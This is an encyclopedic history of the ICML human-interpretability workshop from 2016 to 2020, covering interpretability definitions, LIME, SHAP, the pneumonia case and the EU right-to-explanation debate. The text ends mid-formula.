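# The ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), 2016–2020

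## The workshop, its organisers and the field in 2016

The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) was a one-day meeting for researchers who wanted to help people understand what machine-learning models do. It took place five times between 2016 and 2020, always alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences.

An ICML workshop is a small meeting held within the conference. A few researchers propose a theme, invite speakers and choose short papers, and the conference gives them a room for a day. WHI first met in New York on 23 June 2016. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists twelve workshops for that day, on subjects from differential privacy to music discovery. People present unfinished work at these workshops, as well as work they are publishing elsewhere, so WHI may have contributed little to a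 result presented there.

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. It is a black-box model if a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the rule is too complex or because its owner withholds it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. Researchers dispute the term's exact meaning, and already did at the first WHI. One way to get interpretability is to train a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules. The other is to train whatever model predicts best and afterwards produce an explanation of its output, called a post-hoc explanation. For a spam filter, this might be the few words that counted most against a message. A post-hoc explanation may not show how the model works. WHI welcomed research on both approaches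 from the start.

The short 2016 listing gave a technical reason for meeting, which was that the advances in optimisation and Bayesian inference behind black-box models could now also serve interpretable ones. The 2017 call, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, gave a practical reason. Predictions from learned models were increasingly available to help doctors choose treatments, judges decide on prison sentences and business executives decide which companies to buy. The most accurate models were deep neural networks and other highly complex systems, whose "black-box nature offers little comfort to decision makers". The call gave no example of this, but people in the field usually cited one from a hospital.

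### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a large health-care project compared learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues retold the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one dataset a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

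A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have turned away people whose lives depended on prompt admission. Testing the rule's accuracy on held-out patients could not expose the mistake, because the asthmatics among them had received the same care.

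The project's researchers could delete the rule. They assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew of ways to fix it, such as dropping the asthma feature and retraining. They still rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues note that if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but a person could correct that error by changing a single weight.

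So far this is a story about giving up accuracy for safety. The 2015 paper's own contribution was to argue that on this problem nobody had to. Its model, a GA2M (a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions), has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is the outcome, each x is a feature such as age, β₀ is a constant and g is a fixed function linking the expected outcome to the sum. Every fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can look at on its own, and every fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features together. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 9,847 patients with 46 features each and tested it on 4,352 others. It reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests (a black-box method that averages many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern turned up again, this time as a graph that an expert could delete or redraw.

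The researchers acknowledge that these margins are small. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, which puts it roughly level with the GA2M. That is enough to support the claim that a readable model need not be less accurate. Finding the model's errors, however, depends on someone who knows medicine. The asthma error was easy to spot, but the model also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk, and the researchers only suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was the cause.

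### Organisers, format and proceedings

Caruana was one of five invited speakers at the first WHI. According to the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), the others were Susan Athey, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach. Been Kim of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence organised the workshop with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney, both of IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center.

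Kim held a doctorate from MIT and had built models that people could read directly. Stanford Law School's *Been Kim* page mentions interpretable latent variable models, which describe data through hidden groupings, and Bayesian models of human decisions. After moving to Google Brain, Google's AI research group, Kim turned to explaining already trained neural networks. Malioutov and Varshney had worked together on learning short classification rules from data, and Varshney was also writing about the safety of machine learning.

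Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge joined the organisers in 2017, the last year in which Malioutov appears among them. Four more joined in 2020: Umang Bhatt of Cambridge, Amit Dhurandhar and Dennis Wei of IBM Research, and Alice Xiang of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

| Edition | Date | Place | Organisers | Papers in the arXiv index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23 June 2016 | New York | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney | 24 |
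| 2nd | 10 August 2017 | Sydney | Kim, Malioutov, Varshney, Weller | 9 |
| 3rd | 14 July 2018 | Stockholm | Kim, Varshney, Weller | 17 |
| 4th (merged event) | 14 June 2019 | Long Beach, California | Kim, Varshney, Weller, with Bird, Gonzalez, Jia, Wang, Yu and Zhang | no index known |
| 5th | 17 July 2020 | online | Bhatt, Dhurandhar, Kim, Varshney, Wei, Weller, Xiang | promised in the call; none known |

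The last column counts papers that the organisers indexed on arXiv, a free server where researchers post their papers. It does not measure attendance, and it is slightly off as a count of talks because one of the 24 papers listed for 2016 has a note saying that its authors presented it at #data4good, a workshop on social applications that Varshney co-organised the next day.

The 2018 call for papers, on the ICML workshop's site, asked for four pages and allowed six, excluding references. It welcomed work in progress, position papers and good work recently published elsewhere. Authors heard back within three weeks, and those accepted gave a short talk or presented a poster. In 2020, decisions came sixteen days after the deadline. Review at that speed filters for relevance and basic quality, so acceptance does not mean that anyone checked the results closely.

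The proceedings were "non-archival", meaning that they did not count as formal publication and authors could still publish the same work at a conference or in a journal. Each volume is a web page of links to papers that the authors had posted themselves, so the linked version may differ from what the audience heard. For example, Sara Hooker, Kim and two co-authors spoke in Stockholm on "Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates", but the index edited by Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018), *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, links to the paper under a later title, with a note that it appeared at a large conference in 2019. The 2017 volume, by Kim, Malioutov and colleagues (2017), *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, has a similar case, a paper on active learning that later appeared at a fairness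 conference.

### Other meetings, and a proposal for testing interpretability

WHI was never the only venue for this research. On 9 December 2016, Kim, Andrew Wilson and William Herlands ran a workshop called *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* in Barcelona at NIPS, the other large machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS). Its abstract emphasises discovery more than trust, suggesting that people might learn what drives crime by studying the structure of a model that predicts it well. Caruana presented the pneumonia case there too. The programme (NIPS, 2016) also lists a talk by Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard on joint work with Kim, whose abstract compares the desire for "interpretability" to asking for "good predictions". Both are reasonable wishes but too vague to measure until someone turns them into specific needs.

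Doshi-Velez and Kim developed the idea at length in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They defined a system as interpretable if it can be explained or presented in terms a person understands. They criticised existing work for mostly relying on "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then optimise within that class. This approach gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that bases its predictions on a few typical examples.

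Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that some systems do not need explaining, either because people have tested them thoroughly in use, as with postal-code sorters, or because their mistakes do little harm. Explanation is needed when the formal problem is incomplete, meaning that no one can write down everything the system should do. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can quantify, such as the uncertainty in a missile's tracked location. By contrast, nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or every confounding factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. The pneumonia project is a good example of an incomplete problem, because its models predicted the risk of death under existing care, while the hospital needed to know the risk without that care.

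They propose three levels of evaluation as a remedy. Application-grounded tests put real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, to measure whether the explanation helps them catch errors. These tests should include explanations written by other people for comparison. Human-grounded tests use lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change to the input would change the output. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and score a proxy for explanation quality, such as sparsity.

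Each level is less expensive than the one before it but provides weaker evidence. The third is sound only if someone has already shown with human subjects that the stand-in tracks understanding, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list the choice of stand-ins among the open problems. To address this, they proposed a large table of tasks and methods, with a measured result in each cell, from which an algorithm could extract the factors that matter. They admitted that filling the table would be expensive. Kim taught from the paper in a tutorial at ICML in 2017. The tutorial's slides, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), *Interpretable Machine Learning*, begin with the asthma rule.

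### Early contact with AI safety

Doshi-Velez and Kim give safety as an example of incompleteness, and one work they cite for it is *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), by a WHI founder. Five months before the first workshop, Varshney had borrowed a definition from safety engineering, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm, which one can calculate when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown because someone lacks information that could in principle be obtained.

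Standard training deals with only the first of these. It picks the model h with the lowest average loss on m training examples,

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where L measures the gap between prediction and truth. The average is a poor guide if the examples come from a different population than the future cases, or if some kinds of case hardly occur among them. It can also mislead when the model will serve only a few patients, since a low average is little help to the one it gets wrong. Varshney thought these problems typical of "Type A" applications such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing, and much rarer in "Type B" ones such as choosing news stories for a web portal.

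Varshney presents interpretability as one means of "inherently safe design", which removes a hazard instead of controlling it. Varshney's example is an airship filled with a gas other than hydrogen. In a readable model, a person can spot a quirk of the data and remove it before it does harm, as in the asthma edit. Varshney accepted that this might lower measured accuracy but thought the reduction in uncertainty was worth it. Varshney argues by analogy with engineering, and the paper includes no experiment measuring how often people who read a model find its dangerous quirks.

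*On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer paper by Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016, revised August 2017), adds that explaining a black-box model after the fact and repairing it does not amount to inherently safe design, "because the interpretation is not the decision rule" that makes the predictions. Varshney, a founder of the workshop, thus held that much of the work it invited could not provide this kind of safety. Post-hoc explanations might still help with audits, which both papers count as a different kind of safeguard.

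WHI also had contact with a second group of safety researchers. On the day of the first WHI, ICML hosted another workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, in a different building. Two of its six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. The others included Weller, who joined WHI a year later, and Percy Liang of Stanford, who was also on WHI's list of speakers. Jacob Steinhardt (2016) circulated the call for papers in April. Its topics included how systems could cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs and, close to WHI's subject, how people could "meaningfully monitor" large systems and step in when something went wrong.

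The Reliable workshop took place on the same day as the interpretability workshop at NIPS that December. In Sydney, ICML (2017) scheduled it for the day after WHI, and Weller organised both. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was one sponsor of the December workshop, and its *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* page describes the 29 papers there as work in AI safety.

The shared names do not establish a common programme. Liang was also an organiser of a third workshop on 23 June 2016, on non-convex optimisation, which has no obvious link to AI safety. WHI and MIRI also stated different aims. That August, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) described MIRI's goal in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* as knowing how to train "smarter-than-human AI systems" to do large, useful tasks. WHI's 2016 listing does not mention such systems, or safety of any kind.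 The 2017 call expresses the hope that decision makers can use predictions "safely", and its topics include verifying and debugging models, but it does not name AI safety as a field. The call for NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning* symposium later that year did list "safe AI" among the areas that interpretability would affect, and it gave the rare but serious mistakes of self-driving cars as a reason to look inside models. The people that the call for the fifth WHI aimed to serve were lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals (ICML, 2020).

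## New York 2016: what interpretability means and whether the law requires it

The invited speakers on 23 June 2016 included Susan Athey, an economist; Jacob Feldman, a psychologist who studies how people form concepts; and Hanna Wallach, who works on computational social science. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* listed papers on making tree ensembles or recurrent neural networks readable, and others on brain imaging or musical composition. Three papers contributed to disputes that continued after the workshop. Zachary Lipton asked what "interpretable" means, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues proposed explaining any model without examining its internal workings, and Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed that European law would soon require explanations.

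### Lipton on the meaning of interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, as if everyone agreed on its meaning. Lipton read the literature and concluded that researchers used the word for several different ideas, some of which conflicted.

Lipton begins by arguing that anyone who wants an interpretation of a model that already predicts well must care about something the training objective leaves out. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to pick productive staff and also to be ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a quantity to maximise. Doshi-Velez and Kim later made much the same point when they wrote about incomplete problems.

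People often say they want interpretability so that they can trust a model. If trust means confidence that the model predicts accurately, then testing its accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, whether or not that understanding is useful, or confidence that the model will serve one's real aims. Lipton gives the example of a model for allocating police officers, which we might trust to predict accurately but not to meet ethical or legal requirements.

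A second reason to want interpretability is to learn about causes. A regression that links smoking to lung cancer does not prove that one causes the other, but it gives scientists a hypothesis to test. A third reason is transferability, which is whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton cites the pneumonia model as one that would have failed. The fourth is what Lipton calls informativeness. A diagnostic system can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the system works. Lipton kept revising the paper into 2017 and added a fifth reason, fair and ethical decision-making, citing Goodman and Flaxman's paper.

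An interpretation that meets one of these wishes may not help with another. For example, the similar cases might help the doctor without showing the hospital whether the model will still work if treatment changes.

Lipton then sorts the properties that people call interpretability into two groups. The first is transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model itself works, and it comes in three forms:

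- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, and nobody could for one with a thousand.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
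- Algorithmic transparency: we understand the training procedure. For linear models we can prove that training reaches a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton wrote, we have no such guarantee.

The second group is post-hoc explanation. A system can produce a text justifying its output, or a researcher can draw a picture of what a network has learned. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour around a single input. For example, a saliency map marks the pixels whose change would most affect the output, though Lipton cautions that moving one pixel may produce a very different map. A system can also explain by example, reporting which training cases it treats as most similar to the new one. People can explain their own decisions only post hoc, since nobody can directly inspect how a brain works.

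#### Are linear models easier to interpret?

Lipton disputes the claim, common in 2016, that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, except as it applies to algorithmic transparency. A linear model with thousands of features is no easier to simulate than a network. A linear model is also not decomposable if its features are obscure, and the weights can be misleading even when the features are clear. In Lipton's example, the association between flu and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

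Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a town has 1,000 frail people, 800 of them vaccinated, and 1,000 healthy people, 200 of them vaccinated. Among the frail, 20% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the healthy, the rates are 2% and 4%. Vaccinated people catch flu less often in both groups. But frail people are more likely to get the vaccine, so 164 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 92 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model whose only feature is vaccination gives it a weight of +7.2 percentage points. If we add frailty as a second feature and refit the model by least squares, the weight on vaccination becomes −6 percentage points.

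Anyone could work through either model by hand, and both weights correctly summarize the data given the features. But a reader can still misunderstand what a weight means. Someone who takes the first weight as the effect of the vaccine will get the effect backwards.

Lipton adds that the usual comparison between linear models and deep networks is unfair to the networks. Deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs, which people understand, whereas a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to approach the same accuracy. In Lipton's earlier work on clinical records, linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks only by losing decomposability. Networks also learn rich internal representations that researchers can visualise or put into words. Lipton concedes that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical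 reason why they must.

This is a good argument against the blanket claim, but it does not show that a network is as readable as a linear model with twenty sensible features, and Lipton does not say that it is. A network's advantage in post-hoc explanation matters only if the explanations are faithful, which Lipton gives reasons to doubt.

#### Plausible but misleading explanations

Developers who tune explanations to satisfy the people who receive them may end up with explanations that are convincing but wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model, trained on human players' explanations, describes the strategy in words. This training makes the second model sound more like a player, but it does not ensure that the descriptions match why the first model acted. People also give misleading explanations, and Lipton cites reports that admissions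 officers credit decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton warned against insisting on transparent models. Doing so could rule out any system that matches or surpasses people on complex tasks, and a hospital that chose a weaker model to win doctors' trust might end up with worse care. He advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense. Those who claim transparency can show it directly, while those who offer post-hoc explanations should state their purpose and give evidence that the explanations serve it.

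#### Replies to Lipton

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) accepted the complaint and tried to build on it in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*. They wrote that researchers optimise narrow technical measures and then advertise broad benefits such as "trust" or "debugging". They preferred to treat each method as a diagnostic tool, like an X-ray, which can find a fracture but does not let a doctor "understand" someone's health.

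Chen and colleagues' running example is a data scientist who wants to debug a system that detects objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too vague to test, but after some discussion the worry turns out to be that the system detects tennis rackets by noticing the person who usually holds one. The team can then choose methods that might reveal this error and check whether they do. Chen and colleagues also want the team to try ordinary diagnostics first. They cite a study of people working with AI in which showing the model's confidence was competitive with purpose-built explanations.

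They disagree with Lipton about the division between transparent models and post-hoc explanations. They think this division may affect an explanation's quality but should not affect how anyone uses or evaluates the explanation. The tennis example is hypothetical, and they say most of the links between methods and uses were still missing in 2021.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan had gone further in "Against Interpretability" (2019). In Chen and colleagues' summary, she argues that interpretability is unclear as a unifying concept and may not be useful, so researchers should concentrate on the goals behind it, which they might reach by other means. Lipton had wanted people to say which kind of interpretability they meant, whereas on Krishnan's view they could often drop the word and name their goal, such as finding out whether a model discriminates.

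### LIME: explaining a model from outside

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) defended post-hoc explanation. They wanted methods that can explain any model by sending it inputs and examining its outputs. They argued that using only readable models is too limiting for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is favourable, where the vocabulary is huge and a word like "not" changes the meaning of other words.

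Keeping the explanation separate from the model has other benefits. The explanation can be adapted to the reader. In one reported case, users found 41 rules overwhelming, while in another, a user patiently went through 29,050. The explanation can also use terms that the model does not, such as words when the model's inputs are word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). And an engineer can replace the model, or compare two candidates, without teaching users a new kind of explanation.

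Their own method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which they had introduced in a longer paper the same year. It rests on the idea that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. To explain one prediction, LIME goes through four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a sentence.
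2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to these outputs, usually a linear one with few non-zero weights, so that it matches the close copies best.

The weights of the simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, Πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where x is the input, f is the black-box model and G is the family of simple models allowed. Πₓ measures closeness to x, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of words that g uses. A common choice for L is the squared difference between f and g, multiplied by the closeness weight and added up over the copies.

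Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with the sentence "This is not bad." The scores and closeness weights below are invented, and only "not" and "bad" can be deleted, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Text given to the model | Model's score f (chance of being positive) | Closeness weight | Score from the fitted g |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| This is bad | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
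| This is not | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| This is | 0.50 | 0.1 | −0.17 |

The best-fitting linear model is g = −0.17 + 0.6 × (1 if "not" is present) + 0.4 × (1 if "bad" is present). It is close to f for the original sentence but very inaccurate for "This is", which has little effect on the fit because its weight is so low.

In the explanation, both words push the score up. Ribeiro and colleagues got the same pattern from a real neural network and point out that only the combination "not bad" makes the prediction positive. A linear model has no term for combinations, so it splits the credit between the two words. Someone who saw only the +0.4 might conclude that the network treats "bad" as positive, although "This is bad" scores 0.10. The numbers also depend on how one defines closeness. If all four texts had equal weight, "not" would get 0.3 and "bad" 0.1.

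The evidence that LIME helps people came from the longer paper. Workers without expertise, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, used LIME's explanations to choose which of two models would generalise better, and to improve a model by removing bad features. Both results concern people selecting or repairing models, so they are weaker evidence about whether someone refused a loan could use such an explanation to challenge the refusal.

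Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that local explanations can contradict one another, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently for different inputs, and that even many such explanations may not help someone understand the whole model. They could pick a few representative explanations for text, but did not know how to do the same for images or tables. They also noted that treating a model as a black box makes it harder to incorporate users' corrections. They granted that an interpretable model is preferable when it is just as accurate, and that a black box might be unacceptable or even illegal where the law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

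### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply from May 2018. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the law would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. Companies that violated the regulation could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

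The central provision, Article 22, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

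Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards that people should have, but Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recitals, which form the preamble to an EU law, are not binding, though courts use them to interpret the articles. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) traced how Goodman and Flaxman's argument changed. The first version of the workshop paper relied on the recital. A later version dropped that argument and relied on Articles 13 and 14, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the 2017 journal version, Goodman and Flaxman wrote only that the law "may" create a right to explanation.

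They also said that an explanation should, at a minimum, show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people could ask which features matter most or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. They thought discrimination made this urgent, because deleting race from the data leaves other features that correlate with it, and deleting all of those may make the model useless.

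One of their simulations shows how discrimination can arise without any prejudice in the data. Everyone has a 95% chance of repaying a loan, and a cautious lender approves an applicant only if the 95% confidence interval for their estimated chance of repayment lies entirely above 90%. In samples of 500 people, non-white applicants got no loans when they made up less than 30% of the sample, because the lender had less data about them. A list of influential features might not reveal that cause.

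#### The denial and the reply

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) rejected the claim in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of why it reached a particular decision. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a decision, a credit agency can say what kinds of data it uses and what the score is for. It can normally tell someone how their own data produced their score only after the decision.

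Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR as guaranteeing only a right to the general kind of explanation, which they call a "right to be informed". The wording about explaining a decision appeared in an earlier draft of the law, and legislators seem to have left it out of the binding text on purpose. Wachter and colleagues added that even a binding right would cover few cases, because Article 22 concerns only decisions that are "solely" automated and have significant effects. They thought this gap could make the law ineffective, and they proposed ways to close it.

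Selbst and Powles replied that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person concerned and lets that person do something, such as contest the decision or judge whether they have a discrimination claim. They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the system, together with a person's data, already explains that person's result.

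This is right about complete accounts, but neither side thought the GDPR required one. A company could describe its system in general terms without telling customers anything about their own cases. Selbst and Powles would say that such a description is not "meaningful", so the dispute depends on how that word is interpreted. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, thought the texts were too much of a "strange mishmash" to firmly establish the right, and that countries might interpret them differently.

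#### The Court of Justice decides

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered exactly what a company must disclose about an automated credit rating. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court then referred the question to the CJEU.

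The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to say how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A national law may not bar access to trade secrets as a general rule.

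The Court based the right on Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had proposed. Its ruling is hard to reconcile with the view that people can learn only how a system works in general. The explanation must cover how the company used the person's data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile", according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The ruling also separates transparency from post-hoc explanation, as Lipton had. Publishing a formula offers a kind of transparency, but the Court wants something CK can use, and a statement that a different income would have changed her score is closer to a post-hoc explanation. Such a statement would still have to be faithful to how the score was produced, given the words "actually applied".

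The rule still applies only to solely automated decisions, but the Court has interpreted that term broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that, in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

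The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains an explicit right to explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation that used certain high-risk AI systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover cases where an official or a bank clerk made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

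It is unclear whether Article 86 of the EU AI Act can be used yet. An amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, as 2 December 2027. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the delay as the European Commission proposed it, which concerned Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the amendment kept that scope, the article has applied since the original date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, and a company could argue that until they apply, there is no high-risk system to ask about. For now,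 someone in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

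## Sydney 2017 and Stockholm 2018: testing explanations

Lipton had warned in New York that an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong. At the next two editions, several researchers proposed ways to check explanations. They tested whether importance scores change when the model does, whether similar inputs get similar explanations, whether the features marked as important matter, and how people use the information.

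ICML's programme for Sydney lists invited talks by David Sontag, Pang Wei Koh and Tony Jebara, who spoke about causal models at Netflix. Adrian Weller then moderated a panel with Jebara, Bernhard Schölkopf, Been Kim and Kush Varshney. In Stockholm, Cynthia Rudin and Barbara Engelhardt gave invited talks, and Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg gave one together. The papers included work on fraud detection and electrocardiograms, and the day ended with Rudin, Wattenberg and Hanna Wallach discussing "Machine Learning that Matters Now".

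### Importance scores that move the wrong way

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, and its users often have software score how important each feature is. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that the standard scores in popular packages were inconsistent, meaning that a feature's score can fall when the model changes to rely on it more.

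Their example has two yes/no features, fever and cough, which are independent and each true half the time. Model A outputs 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B does the same but adds 10 whenever there is a cough, so cough matters more in B than in A. Model A's tree splits on fever first, and model B's splits on cough first.

One standard method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, the average in A starts at 20, rises to 40 after the fever split and reaches 80 after the cough split, so cough gets 40. In B it starts at 25 and rises to 50 after the cough split, so cough gets 25. Another standard score, called gain, adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the squared error over the whole dataset. Cough's gain falls from 800 in A to 625 in B.

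Both scores go wrong because the later split gets most of the credit for the combination. Lundberg and Lee replaced them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The rule averages over every order in which the features could be introduced:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

N is the set of all M features, φᵢ is the credit for feature i, and f(S) is the model's average output when we know only the patient's values for the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orderings, so each has a weight of one half.

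| What we know about the patient | Average output, model A | Average output, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Has a fever | 40 | 45 |
| Has a cough | 40 | 50 |
| Has both | 80 | 90 |

In model A, cough adds 20 if we introduce it first and 40 if we introduce it second, so its score is the average, 30. Fever adds the same amounts and also scores 30. In model B, cough adds 25 or 45, so it scores 35. Fever still adds 20 or 40 and scores 30. The scores also add up to the gap between this patient's output and the average output, which is 60 in A and 65 in B.

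A Shapley value cannot fall the way the standard scores did. The weights are never negative and are the same for every model, so if a feature adds at least as much as before in every ordering, its average cannot drop. Lundberg and Lee cite a proof that Shapley values are the only way of splitting an output into feature scores that is consistent in this sense, adds up exactly to the output and gives nothing to missing features. The proof takes the definition of f(S) as given. A follow-up, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), reports that permutation scores, which measure how much worse a model does when a feature's values are shuffled, are also consistent.

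The formula sums over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Lundberg and Lee's main technical contribution was an exact algorithm for trees. Its running time grows only as TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. It could explain a prediction from thousands of trees with hundreds of inputs in a fraction of a second. They called the scores SHAP values, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

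Consistent scores can still mislead a reader. In model A, neither symptom has any effect without the other, but the scores of 30 and 30 do not show this. LIME had the same problem with "not bad".

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, proposed judging an explanation by what its recipient can do with it. The recipient, which they call the target model, may be a person or a simple algorithm. A procedure is δ-interpretable if the information I that it passes to the target model M satisfies

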